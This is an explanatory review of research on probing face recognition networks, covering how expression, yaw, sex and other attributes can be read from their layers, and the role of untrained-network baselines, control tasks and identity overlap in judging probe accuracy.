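The fall in expressivity for yaw is more convincing, because the regression error also rose. The paper's numbers for age don't fit its description. Expressivity in the ResNet was 1.22 at 50,000 iterations, 1.39 at 100,000 and 1.19 at 200,000, so it can't have peaked in the first 25,000 unless it fell and then rose again by 100,000. The regression error correspondingly fell from 8.06 to 7.70 years and then rose to 8.11, so age was about as easy to predict at the end as at 50,000 iterations.

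Pal and colleagues found a similar fall in the expressivity of yaw in three body recognition networks. They trained each network for 11 epochs (full passes through the training images) and measured expressivity in the final layer.

| Network | Yaw: epoch 1 to 11 | Sex: epoch 1 to 11 | BMI: epoch 1 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-Former | 0.25 to 0.15 | 0.33 to 0.29 | 0.50 to 0.68 |
| SemReID | 0.25 to 0.01 | 0.21 to 0.16 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
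| PFD | 0.71 to 0.41 | 0.49 to 0.43 | 0.99 to 1.23 |

Information about yaw fell and information about BMI rose in all three networks, as you would expect if training favours what stays the same between images of one person. But information about sex, which also stays the same, fell slightly in every network, possibly because sex narrows down who someone is much less than BMI does. A network that gets better at telling people apart would then reveal more about BMI almost automatically, much as identity reveals age in IJB-C.

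Dhar and colleagues also relate their results to a debate about whether networks compress information by discarding what is irrelevant to their task. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had described training as a fitting phase followed by a compression phase. Saxe and colleagues argued that networks compress irrelevant information while they are still fitting the relevant information. Dhar's group say that their results support Saxe and colleagues, because the expressivity of yaw, sex and age fell while that of identity rose. However, this argument assumes that expressivity measures information content, an interpretation Dhar's group had rejected when explaining why identity rose with depth. If expressivity measures predictability, its fall for yaw shows that yaw became harder for T to predict, and the network may have kept the information in a form that T couldn't use.

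## Emily Schwartz and colleagues, 2023, on facial expression in identity-trained networks

A person's expression, like the angle of their head, can change between photographs, so a network doesn't obviously need to encode it to recognize faces. In the experiments of Diniz and William Robson Schwartz, smiling became harder to predict in the deeper layers. Emily Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Classical View*, found the opposite trend for expression. Their probes could barely predict expression from the early layers of identity-trained networks, but in the last block they picked the correct expression out of seven 44% of the time.

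### Does recognising a person mean discarding the expression?

The question comes from neuroscience. Colón, Castillo and O'Toole (2021), in *Facial expression is retained in deep networks trained for face identification*, recount that some patients can recognise faces but not facial expressions, while others have the reverse problem. The classical explanation is that the brain has two separate pathways. The one for recognising people runs along the underside of the temporal lobe, through the fusiform face area. The one for recognising expressions runs along the side of the brain, through the superior temporal sulcus. On this view, each pathway discards the information that the other uses.

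More recent findings don't fit this well. Researchers have trained classifiers on activity in the fusiform face area and predicted whether an expression was positive or negative. They have also predicted identity from activity in the superior temporal sulcus. One area of the macaque brain carries both kinds of information.

Schwartz and colleagues suggest that recognizing identity and recognizing expression help each other, an idea they call the Integrated Representation of Identity and Expression Hypothesis. Thin lips in a photograph might be a feature of the person or the result of a tightly pressed mouth. A system that can tell which effects come from the expression is less likely to mistake them for features of the person. The hypothesis predicts that expression becomes easier to read in a network trained only on identity, and that the network uses increasingly different features for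 identity and expression because it is separating them.

A neural network can show whether a system has to discard expression to recognise people, though, as Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show how the brain works. In her dissertation, *Reevaluating the Ventral and Lateral Temporal Neural Pathways in Face Processing* (2024), Emily Schwartz compares identity and expression networks with recordings from 24 face-selective electrodes in people's brains. She argues that the brain represents identity and expression in shared areas.

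### Four kinds of network

All the networks were small DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of every earlier layer in its block. They had one convolutional layer followed by three *dense blocks* of three layers each, and took greyscale images of 48 by 48 pixels. Schwartz and colleagues made ten copies of each of four kinds, with different random starting weights:

- Identity networks learned to name 1,503 people from 28,709 CelebA photographs. They were right on 26.5% of new photographs, where guessing would be right less than 0.1% of the time.
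- Expression networks learned seven expressions from the same number of photographs in another collection, FER2013. They reached 63.5%, close to the 65% reported for people.
- Scene networks learned 21 types of land use from 1,890 images, and reached 81.0%.
- Untrained networks kept their random weights.

They then froze the networks and attached linear probes, which they call readouts, to the first convolutional layer and to the end of each dense block. They trained the probes on a fourth dataset, the Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces (KDEF), in which 70 people each pose seven expressions: surprised, angry, fearful, disgusted, sad, neutral and happy. The classes are therefore balanced, and chance accuracy is 14.3%.

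### Testing on an unseen viewpoint

Schwartz and colleagues used KDEF photographs taken from the front and from 45 degrees to either side. They trained each probe on two of these views and tested it on the third, then averaged the results over the three choices of test view.

Testing on a view the probe wasn't trained on is harder than testing on new photographs from a familiar angle. Suppose a probe on the raw pixels learns to predict happiness from a bright patch low in the middle of the image, where teeth are visible. When the head turns, the teeth move and the rule fails. To succeed, a probe needs features that respond to a smile in much the same way whichever way the head is turned. An early layer can therefore score low even if it contains information about expression, because a probe might predict expression well from that layer for the two familiar views and still fail on the third.

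The test is also easier because the same 70 people appear in training and testing. As described earlier, a probe for sex could then succeed just by recognising each person. The overlap matters less for expression, since a person's identity doesn't reveal which of seven expressions they are posing. But the probe was trained on images of the same person making the same expression from two other angles, so it might do worse on strangers.

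The paper is also inconsistent about the number of test images. With three views of every pose, there are 2,940 images, so holding out one view should leave 980 for testing, but the paper's summary of its datasets gives 294 to 420. Those numbers would fit holding out seven people or one expression. The rest of the paper repeatedly describes held-out views, so the summary probably describes a different version of the test.

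### Accuracy by depth

These are the results for the identity networks:

| Input to the probe | Expression | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 20.4% | 6.3% |
| First convolutional layer | 17.6% | 9.6% |
| First dense block | 16.7% | 11.9% |
| Second dense block | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| Third dense block | 44.4% | 53.8% |
| Chance | 14.3% | 1.4% |

Schwartz and colleagues emphasise that expression accuracy rises along with identity accuracy, which is true from the second dense block onwards. Before that block, the expression probes did worse than a probe on the pixels. Expression accuracy rose 27 points between the first convolutional layer and the third dense block, and about 21 of those points came in the third block.

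The final accuracy is high for a network trained without expression labels. The networks trained on expression reached 53.4% on the same test, only nine points more. Transfer was weaker in the other direction. A probe for identity reached 20.2% on the expression networks, compared with 53.8% on the identity networks.

### What the untrained and scene networks add

In the untrained networks, expression accuracy was 16.5%, 16.2%, 15.5% and 16.5% at the four depths, never far above chance. These results show that the architecture and the probe alone did not produce the 44.4% accuracy, though random features can do better on other attributes. Zhong and colleagues had no such baseline.

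The scene networks, whose training included no faces, reached 15.9%, 16.0%, 23.5% and 33.0%. Their accuracy also rose with depth, and at the second dense block it was half a percentage point above that of the identity networks. Any benefit of identity training for expression appears in the last block.

| Network (third dense block) | Expression | Gain over untrained | Identity | Gain over untrained |
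|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16.5% | | 6.1% | |
| Scene | 33.0% | 16.5 points | 29.6% | 23.5 points |
| Identity | 44.4% | 27.9 points | 53.8% | 47.7 points |
| Expression | 53.4% | 36.9 points | 20.2% | 14.1 points |

The scene networks achieved about 59% (16.5/27.9) of the identity networks' gain in expression accuracy, so that much of the improvement doesn't require training on identity, or even on faces. Learning to classify almost any kind of image may give a network filters for shapes and textures that also respond to an open mouth or a raised eyebrow.

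The true share could be higher, because the scene networks had only about a fifteenth as many training images. The remaining 11 points are also hard to attribute. Unlike the scene networks, the identity networks were both trained on faces and trained to identify them, and the experiment doesn't separate these two differences. Training a network on faces for a task unrelated to identity or expression would help.

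Training on photographs of objects can have a similar effect on responses to emotional pictures in general. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* reports emotion-selective neurons in every layer of a VGG-16 trained to recognise objects, with stronger selectivity in the deeper layers. The same network with random weights did not show this effect.

### Measuring the angle between identity and expression

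If a probe can decode both identity and expression from a layer, the two might depend on the same features or on different ones. Schwartz and colleagues measured the overlap with a *congruence coefficient*, which the statistician Krzanowski introduced in 1979.

They averaged a layer's responses to each person over all expressions, then used principal component analysis to find the five directions in which these averages differed most. They found five directions for expression in the same way, averaging the responses to each expression over all people. The averages for the seven expressions can differ in at most six independent directions, so five capture nearly all the differences between them, but five may leave out many of the differences between the averages for the 70 people.

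If θᵢⱼ is the angle between identity direction i and expression direction j, the coefficient is

C = Σᵢ Σⱼ cos² θᵢⱼ,

summed over all 25 pairs. It is 5 if the two sets of directions span the same space, and 0 if every identity direction is at right angles to every expression direction.

In a smaller example, a layer has three neurons, with two directions for identity and two for expression. People differ only in neurons 1 and 2, and expressions differ only in neurons 2 and 3. Because neuron 2 is shared, one pair of directions has a squared cosine of 1 and the other three pairs have 0, so the coefficient is 1 out of a possible 2. If a later layer had a fourth neuron and expressions differed only in neurons 3 and 4, the coefficient would fall to 0. A probe could then read the expression without interference from identity.

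The coefficient fell from layer to layer in both the identity networks and the expression networks. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that the networks *disentangle* identity from expression, meaning that they move the two into separate directions.

Two random sets of five directions in a layer of n values have an expected coefficient of 25/n. The last layer has fewer values than the first, so the difference in layer size would raise the coefficient and doesn't explain its fall.

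The overlap might shrink in deeper layers for reasons that have little to do with faces. In an early layer, the activations of neighbouring neurons tend to rise and fall together, so a few broad patterns, such as the brightness of the lower face, could dominate both kinds of difference. Deeper layers have more varied features, which could reduce the overlap whatever the network had learned. The coefficient also fell in the scene networks, although it stayed higher than in the face networks. Schwartz and colleagues report it only for the three trained kinds of network, so we can't tell how much of the fall comes from passing an image through several layers of filters, which results from untrained networks would help show.

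### Does separating one help to separate the other?

Schwartz and colleagues compare disentangling identity and expression to loosening a knot by pulling on both ends of the yarn. By this analogy, a network that learns to separate people would also separate expressions to some extent.

The rise in expression accuracy fits this idea, but the scene networks' results make it weaker evidence. Those networks were trained without faces, so their training did not require separating a person from an expression, yet they achieved 59% of the gain. They were also more accurate than the expression networks at identity, by 29.6% to 20.2%. We would expect the reverse if learning expressions were especially helpful for separating people. One possible reason is that a network trained on expressions benefits from ignoring who is making them, as the classical view predicts.

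Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, saying that transfer from scenes to faces was similar to transfer between the two face tasks, so their findings can't explain why the brain has regions specialised for faces. They leave open why a scene network works so well. The congruence coefficient is better evidence for the hypothesis, because the face networks separated identity from expression more fully than the scene networks did. This evidence is still indirect, because a network can represent two kinds of information in separate directions without either having helped it to find the other.

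One could test the hypothesis more directly by stopping a network from representing expression and checking whether it became worse at recognising people. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2020) did something close to this for privacy reasons in *Learning Emotional-Blinded Face Representations*. They first showed that a classifier could read expressions from the embedding of a ResNet-50 trained on VGGFace2. They then trained three extra layers to transform the embedding so that an expression classifier would label every face as neutral. Recognition got only slightly worse. This suggests that recognition doesn't need information about expression in the final embedding, but the original network stayed frozen, so its earlier layers could still have used that information to identify the person.

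Another possible test of the hypothesis is to train one network on both tasks. Tazi, Berger and Freiwald (2023), in *Emergence of Interpretable Functional Specialization in Neural Networks*, trained one VGG11 network on identity, one on expression and one on both. The joint network did at least as well on each task as the network trained for that task alone. The hypothesis would predict this result, but the joint network also had twice as many training images.

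Tazi and colleagues present their results as showing that a network trained on one task does poorly on the other. They compare each network with one trained for the task being tested. By that standard, the identity networks of Schwartz and colleagues also did poorly on expression, scoring 44.4% against 53.4% for expression training, so the two groups disagree less than it seems. Tazi and colleagues also trained their main identity network from scratch on about 2,000 images of 35 people, which is very little for learning general features of faces.

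### Small images, weak recognition and coarse pooling

In a 48-by-48-pixel image, a mouth is only a few pixels high, so the image may not capture slight differences between expressions. The low resolution probably lowered accuracy for all four kinds of network.

The identity networks were also much weaker than a real face recognition system. They named 26.5% of photographs correctly, which is far above chance with 1,503 people, but the ResNet50s of Diniz and William Robson Schwartz reached 92.4% on their own identification test. A network that has only partly learned to recognise people may not yet have learned to ignore their expressions. Dhar and colleagues found that yaw became harder to predict from an embedding as training went on, and the same could happen to expression.

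The pooling before each probe affects the shape of the curve. Schwartz and colleagues averaged every feature map over windows of 8 by 8 positions, whatever the size of the map. Working through the architecture, and assuming that the windows don't overlap, gives these proportions:

| Layer | Size of each map | Share of the map in one window |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 48 by 48 | 1/36 |
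| First dense block | 48 by 48 | 1/36 |
| Second dense block | 24 by 24 | 1/9 |
| Third dense block | 12 by 12 | 4/9 |

Filters in the first layer respond to tiny details, such as an edge at the corner of the mouth. Averaging over 64 positions blurs these details, which may be why the first layer did worse than the pixels it was computed from. Both probes had 2,304 inputs, but the pixel probe had one value per position, while the first-layer probe had averages from 64 filters at only 36 positions.

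In the last block, a single window covers almost half of the map. That may help on an unseen viewpoint, because the average barely changes when a feature moves within the window. Pooling could therefore lower accuracy in the early layers and raise it in the last one. It can't explain the whole rise, since the untrained networks had the same pooling and stayed near 16%, but some of the difference between the second and third blocks could come from the size of the windows. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by reducing all their convolutional layers to the same 3 by 3 grid.

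### Expression in stronger face networks

Colón and colleagues had already studied a much stronger network, a ResNet-101 trained on 5.7 million images. They used only its 512-value embedding, so their results don't show how accuracy changes from layer to layer. They trained linear classifiers on 4,060 KDEF images of 58 people, seen from the front, from 45 degrees and in full profile. They trained each classifier on one view and tested it on other views of a person who wasn't in its training images.

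Happiness was the easiest expression to recognise, at 76.8% correct, followed by surprise, disgust, anger, neutral, sadness and fear. Fear reached 42.0%, close to the average of 44.4% that Schwartz and colleagues measured for all seven expressions with familiar people, so weak identity training does not explain why expression survives. Within the photographs of one person, though, the embedding varied more with viewpoint than with expression, which shows that a linear classifier can easily find expression even when it is a small part of the embedding.

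In *Emerged human-like facial expression representation in a deep convolutional neural network*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) used controls like those of Schwartz and colleagues. They compared VGG-Face, a network trained to recognise 2,622 people, with a VGG-16 trained on objects and an untrained VGG-Face. In the last convolutional layer of each network, they selected neurons whose responses differed significantly between expressions but not between people. They trained a classifier on these neurons' responses to posed photographs, then tested it on 4,800 everyday photographs showing six expressions.

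| Network | Neurons selected | Accuracy on everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face, trained on identity | 1.25% | 29.6% |
| VGG-16, trained on objects | 0.83% | 23.3% |
| VGG-Face, untrained | 0.64% | 21.6% |
| Chance | | 16.7% |

The percentages of selected neurons are not very informative, because a test at the 1% level would flag up to about 1% of neurons even if none responded to expression. The accuracies are more useful, and all three are above chance. Object training produced only about 22% of the gain from identity training, compared with 59% for scene training in the DenseNets. The total gain was just eight points, and the networks, layers and test faces all differed, so neither figure is a general estimate of how much comes from training on faces.

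Zhou and colleagues also compared the networks' mistakes with people's. Only the identity-trained network tended to confuse the same expressions as people did, for example fear with surprise. When the researchers gradually blended one expression into another, this network also switched its answer more abruptly, as people do. Zhou and colleagues conclude that human-like perception of expressions requires experience with faces. That may be right, but a classifier with clearer information usually switches more abruptly, so the abrupt switching may just reflect the network's higher accuracy.

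More recent networks also seem to encode expression. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) used a single linear transformation to map embeddings from ArcFace, AdaFace and related networks into the embedding spaces of models that connect images with text. This let people search stored embeddings with descriptions such as "a smiling young woman with blond hair". The searches worked much better than with a random transformation. But Rubab and colleagues average their scores over many descriptions, most of which involve other attributes, so the scores don't measure how much the embeddings reveal about expression.

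For the effect of depth in a larger network, there is some older evidence in *FaceNet2ExpNet* (2016). For each neuron in a VGG-16 trained on faces, the researchers took the 100 images that activated it most and checked whether a few expressions dominated. They counted far fewer expression-sensitive neurons in the fully connected layers than in the pooling layers before them. However, the fully connected layers are also much smaller. Dividing the counts by the standard sizes of these layers gives the following shares for the two sets of test images:

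| Layer | Neurons | Sensitive, CK images | Sensitive, Oulu-CASIA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth pooling layer | 100,352 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| Fifth pooling layer | 25,088 | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| First fully connected layer | 4,096 | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| Second fully connected layer | 4,096 | 6.1% | 0.8% |

The share of expression-sensitive neurons hardly changes until the last of these layers on the CK images, and falls from each layer to the next on the Oulu-CASIA images. Neither pattern resembles the steep rise in the DenseNets, but counting sensitive neurons is a different measurement from testing a probe on an unseen viewpoint. A layer with few such neurons may still carry expression in weighted sums of many neurons' activations.

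## Whether high accuracy shows that the network learned the attribute

Emily Schwartz and her colleagues could attribute their probes' success at classifying expression to the network's training, because the same probes barely beat chance on untrained networks. The result may be less clear for other attributes. Kutluozen and colleagues argue that a linear probe can succeed on any sufficiently rich set of features, including random ones. If so, a probe could detect eyeglasses with high accuracy in a network that has learned nothing about them.

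### Why random features can be enough

A random feature is a number computed from a photograph with weights that nobody has trained, such as the response of a random filter. Write ω for one random choice of weights and ψ(x, ω) for the feature it gives on photograph x. Kutluozen and colleagues build on earlier work by Rahimi and Recht. They assume that the attribute z can be written as a weighted average over all possible random features:

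z(x) = average over ω of β(ω) ψ(x, ω).

No feature is larger than K, and the average of β² is at most R². Now draw d features independently. For any error ε and any probability of failure δ, if

d ≥ K²R²/(εδ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a linear readout of those d features that predicts z with a mean squared error of at most ε. For several attributes at once, multiply the required d by their number.

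The proof treats the d features as a random sample of all features. The readout multiplies each sampled feature by its weight β(ω) and averages the results to estimate the weighted average over all features. The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, which shrinks as d grows.

R measures how complicated the attribute is in terms of these features. If K is 1 and R is 10, 200,000 features are enough to achieve an error of 0.01 with 95% probability. An attribute that depends on fine detail could have a far larger R and need far more features.

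The proposition guarantees only that a good readout exists. A probe still has to find it from a limited number of labelled faces.

### Three further tests

Kutluozen and colleagues call the usual measure *forward R²*, the share of an attribute's variation that a linear probe explains. It is 1 when the probe predicts perfectly and 0 when it always predicts the average. They propose three tests of whether the attributes also account for most of the variation in the layer.

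*Reverse predictivity* swaps the input and the output. A linear regression predicts the layer's activations f from the attributes, and its score is

reverse R² = 1 − (average of ‖f − f̂‖²)/(average of ‖f − f̄‖²),

where f̂ is the prediction and f̄ is the layer's average activation. For a single yes-or-no attribute, the best prediction is the average activation of each class, so reverse R² is the share of the layer's variation that lies between the two averages.

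Suppose one neuron is on for faces with glasses and off for all others, and 99 other neurons vary by the same amount for unrelated reasons. A probe can predict glasses perfectly from the first neuron, so forward R² is 1, but reverse R² is only 1/100 because glasses explain none of the variance in the other 99. In the face embedding that Parde and colleagues studied, a probe could predict sex accurately, although sex explained on average only 0.45% of a neuron's variance. This average is the reverse R² after rescaling all neurons to the same variance.

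In most layers, the maximum possible reverse R² is below 1, because 40 attributes can explain no more variation than the layer's 40 largest principal components do. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report reverse R² as a share of this maximum.

*Spectral concentration* measures whether the attributes line up with the layer's main directions. To calculate it for 40 attributes, researchers take the 40 largest principal components, rescale them to equal variance and average the share of each component that the attributes predict. In the remaining test, transfer to new conditions, researchers train a probe on one kind of image and test it on another. Emily Schwartz and colleagues ran such a test by holding out a viewpoint.

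### Random and trained networks in a simulation

To try out the tests, Kutluozen and colleagues simulated data with two attributes, the coordinates of a random point in a square. They passed each point through 256 random cosine functions and then through a small network of adjustable width. They left some copies of the network with random weights and trained others to output the coordinates, with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

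The random networks' forward R² rose with width and was close to 1 at about 100 neurons, as good as the trained networks. These are the results at a width of 1,024, where the transfer test trained the probe on points near the centre of the square and tested it on points further out:

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Transfer R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
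| Trained, without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.79 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Only reverse R² clearly separates the random network from both trained ones at this width. The other two tests worked better in narrower networks, so they could be less useful on the very wide layers of a face recognition network.

Reverse R² also fell to 0.79 without weight decay, although that network had learned the coordinates just as well. Reverse R² measures how much of the layer's variation the attributes account for, and training can change this without changing how well the network does its task, so it is only an indirect measure of learning.

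### The results on CelebA

Kutluozen and colleagues then applied reverse predictivity and spectral concentration to 20,000 CelebA photographs and all 40 attributes. They couldn't run their transfer test because it needs the same scenes in two visual styles. They used Meta's DINOv3 and OpenAI's CLIP, which are general-purpose image models, not face recognition networks. Both are *transformers*, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly combine information between them. For DINOv3, they probed both a summary vector and the average over all patches. Each cell gives the result for the trained model, followed by the average for five untrained copies.

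| Features | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, summary | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.61 / 0.98 | 28% / 7% | 0.15 / 0.02 |
| DINOv3, patches | 0.41 / 0.11 | 0.25 / 0.09 | 0.68 / 0.99 | 36% / 9% | 0.17 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.41 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 1.00 | 28% / 11% | 0.16 / 0.03 |

The trained models score higher on every test, but the 40 attributes reach only about a third of the ceiling. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that training adds structure related to the attributes without making them the main content of the features. This conclusion seems right. There was little reason to expect a share near 100%, because CelebA's list leaves out most of what differs between photographs, including the background.

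In ordinary probing, forward R² was three to six times as high in the trained networks as in the untrained ones, but the comparison was unfair to the untrained ones. Kutluozen and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, with the same penalty for every network. Random features vary much less than trained features, so a probe needs larger weights to use them and is penalised more. In an earlier test on drawn scenes, choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised an untrained DINOv3's forward R² from 0.33 to 0.66, but the trained model's only from 0.88 to 0.91. They didn't repeat this on CelebA, so the true gap there is probably smaller than the measured one.

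The untrained transformers also didn't produce the rich random features described in the proposition. Nearly all the variation in their output lay in about two directions, compared with 32 to 48 in the trained models. A random network with more varied output might have done better.

### When an untrained network does as well

An untrained network succeeded most clearly on the drawn scenes, where the probes had to find the positions of people and animals. An untrained ResNet-50 reached a forward R² of 0.95, slightly above the 0.93 of a trained ResNet-50, while untrained transformers ranged from 0.45 to 0.74. The face networks in the main probing experiments are convolutional, like the ResNet, so the transformers' lower scores are weak evidence that random features would fail in face networks.

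A probe on the raw pixels, shrunk to 32 by 32, scored even higher, at 0.995. A probe on an untrained layer can therefore score highly if the layer preserves most of the image.

Kutluozen and colleagues also tested an untrained DINOv3 on drawings of smiley faces. It matched the trained model on the position, size and skin colour of the face, with an R² above 0.85 for each. On eye colour and the geometry of the eyes and mouth, its R² was at most 0.23, while the trained model reached 0.67 to 0.99. Photographs might show a similar division, with random features doing better on hats than on narrow eyes. If so, high accuracy for hats is weaker evidence of learning than the same accuracy for narrow eyes, but measuring how much weaker would require testing an untrained network on the same photographs.

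### What the reverse tests can't show

A network may represent an attribute well despite a low reverse score, because all the tests are linear and a layer may arrange the attribute along a curve.

Suppose a layer has two neurons that respond only to yaw, z, which is evenly distributed from −1 for a head turned fully left to 1 for a head turned fully right. The first neuron outputs z. The second outputs 5z², so it is high for either profile and low for a frontal face. A linear probe can recover yaw perfectly from the first neuron. But the second neuron has no linear relationship with yaw and accounts for 87% of the layer's variation, so reverse R² is 0.13, or 15% of its ceiling. Spectral concentration is zero because the largest component is the second neuron. Yaw determines everything in this layer, even though these two scores make it look like a minor part.

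The tests also give little weight to attributes in directions with low variance, which could still matter to the network. Forward probing can miss information too. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a transformer with a nonlinear output stage to do modular division. In some runs the transformer was about 95% accurate, while a linear probe on the same hidden values was about 20% accurate.

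A high reverse score doesn't prove that a network learned the attribute either. On dSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a plain background, the untrained DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.61 and the trained one had 0.09. When position and size account for most of the differences between images, a network that roughly copies its input will score well. Comparing trained and untrained networks with an ordinary probe is a more useful way to find out whether training produced an attribute.

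### Layers with 802,816 values

Diniz and William Robson Schwartz probed layers with up to 802,816 values, enough for a linear classifier to fit any labels on their 2,048 training faces. They tested the probes on other photographs, where a classifier that had only memorised the training images would be right half the time. Accuracies of 80% or more therefore rule out memorisation. They don't show that the network learned the attribute, because a classifier trained on random features can also work on new photographs.

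PLS makes it easy to see why. With activations centred on their average, the first component gives a new face x the score

s(x) = Σ yᵢ h(xᵢ)·h(x),

where yᵢ is the label of training face i, +1 or −1, and h is the layer's output. Each product h(xᵢ)·h(x) measures how similar the two faces look to the layer, so the probe holds a vote among 2,048 training faces in which the more similar faces count for more. Even random filters tend to give similar outputs for similar photographs. Two faces with dark frames in the same place will resemble each other a little more than either resembles a bare face, and over 2,048 votes this can be enough.

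The proposition counts independent random draws, so 802,816 is too high a figure for the layer's richness. In an untrained network, the first layer would contain only 64 random filters, each applied at 12,544 positions. But it would still have more than five times as many outputs as the photograph has colour values, so it could preserve most of the picture, and a probe on it might do about as well as a probe on the pixels.

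Diniz and Schwartz themselves raised the concern that high accuracy may not show that the network learned the attribute, but their 2021 paper has no untrained-network baseline to test this. Diniz's thesis includes one, and it confirms the concern for the first layers. The accuracy curves for those layers therefore mostly show how visible an attribute is in an aligned photograph.

### Random labels for words

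Unlike an untrained baseline, a control task keeps the trained network and replaces the labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a language model. Their probes predicted which of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb, applied to each word.

The control task gives every distinct word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. For example, "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. It can do this only for words in its training data, which sets the highest score it can reach without lucky guesses.

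| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but more than 21 on the random one, so most of its extra capacity went into memorising words. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real task, which is a good reason to prefer the smallest probe that is accurate enough.

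Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer reached 96.6% accuracy, slightly lower than on the first layer, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising the word itself. A probe on an untrained version of the network was nearly as accurate as the one on the second layer, at 96.3%, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Probes on two networks can therefore reach similar accuracy for different reasons, so a tie with an untrained network doesn't prove that training added nothing.

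### Random labels for people

Hewitt and Liang's control can be adapted to faces by assigning random labels to people instead of words. A researcher tosses a coin for each person and gives all of that person's photographs the resulting label, heads or tails. The researcher then trains a probe on some of the photographs and tests whether it predicts the labels of the others.

Suppose a coin toss assigns one of two labels to each of 100 people, and each person has 20 photographs, half of which go into the training set. In a good embedding, each person's photographs form a tight cluster. A linear probe on 512 values can usually separate 100 such clusters under any assignment of the labels, so it could be almost 100% accurate on the new photographs even though the labels mean nothing. If 50 of the people are in the training set and the other 50 are in the test set, accuracy should fall to 50%,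 because the first group's coin tosses carry no information about the second group's.

Hewitt and Liang intended control accuracy to measure the power of the probe, but it also depends on the representation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it fell substantially when the probes were applied to a random language model. That paper used words, but the effect should be much stronger with faces, because a face recognition network learns to make identity easy to read. If the same people appear in the probe's training and test sets, subtracting control accuracy would penalise the embedding for being good at recognition. The control is more useful as a measure of how far these shared people can inflate a score.

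In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from smartphone recordings. They shuffled the diagnoses between people, giving all of a person's recordings the same diagnosis, and allowed recordings of the same person in both the training and test sets. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

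With voice recordings of 22 people, classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses scored around 0.95. The classifier trained on the true diagnoses scored about the same, so there was little or no sign that it had learned anything about the disease. With recordings of people tapping on the screen, the classifier trained on the true diagnoses scored higher than nearly all of those trained on shuffled ones, which suggests that it detected some signs of the disease as well as recognizing individuals. Scores on shuffled diagnoses fell when the researchers included more people, because the classifiers had more individuals to memorize.

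When the same people appear in the training and test data, recognizing them can be enough for a perfect score, but the data may still contain a real signal of the attribute. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* describes brain recordings from people with and without depression. Classification scored 0.9996 when the training and test data shared people and 0.939 when they didn't. A classifier trained only to identify people also recovered every diagnosis when the researchers looked up the diagnosis of the person it named.

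The version of the control that gives each person one random label suits attributes that stay the same for each person, such as sex. It works poorly for smiling because it removes the variation between photographs of the same person that makes smiling hard to predict. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) contains a similar objection to the language version, which gives each word a fixed tag and so removes the ambiguity of real words.

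### How much shared people could matter in the 2021 curves

Diniz and Schwartz drew their two samples from CelebA's combined training and validation splits, and they don't mention preventing the same person from appearing in both samples. These splits contain about 182,000 photographs of roughly 9,000 people, which allows a rough estimate of the overlap.

When about half the photographs have an attribute, the probe trains on 1.1% of the pool. If a validation face belongs to someone with 20 photographs, which is about average, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the other 19 is in the training set. If the probe were 80% accurate on people who are not in the training set, recognising those who are would raise its overall accuracy by less than four points, even if it got all of their faces right.

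The overlap is much greater for rare attributes. The two samples together need 4,096 photographs that have the attribute, or about 2.25% of the pool. For the rarest attributes, such as Bald, that is nearly every photograph in CelebA that has the attribute, and a quarter of them go into training. If a person has five bald photographs and one is in the validation sample, there is a 68% chance that at least one of the others is in the training sample. By the same reasoning, an accuracy of 80% on bald people who are not in the training sample could rise by as much as 14 points.

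These figures are upper limits on how much the accuracy is inflated, because the probes' training set had only one photograph of most people and identity is hard to read from most layers before the last few. But since identity is easier to read in the last layers, any inflation would grow with depth, which could make it look as if the network gradually learned an attribute. The result most in doubt is a slow rise in accuracy across layers for a rare attribute that stays the same across a person's photographs.

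The drop in accuracy at deeper layers for attributes such as Smiling is less likely to come from having the same people in the training and test data, because that overlap should raise accuracy at those layers if it has any effect. Accuracies on CelebA's standard test set also avoid this problem, because that set shares no people with the training or validation sets.

### Age, ethnicity and sex in networks trained on objects

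An attribute can also be readable because a network learned general visual features, without any training on identity. Emily Schwartz and colleagues found this for expression in networks trained on scenes. In *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025), Krug and Stober looked for age, ethnicity and sex in VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, three networks trained on ImageNet's object categories.

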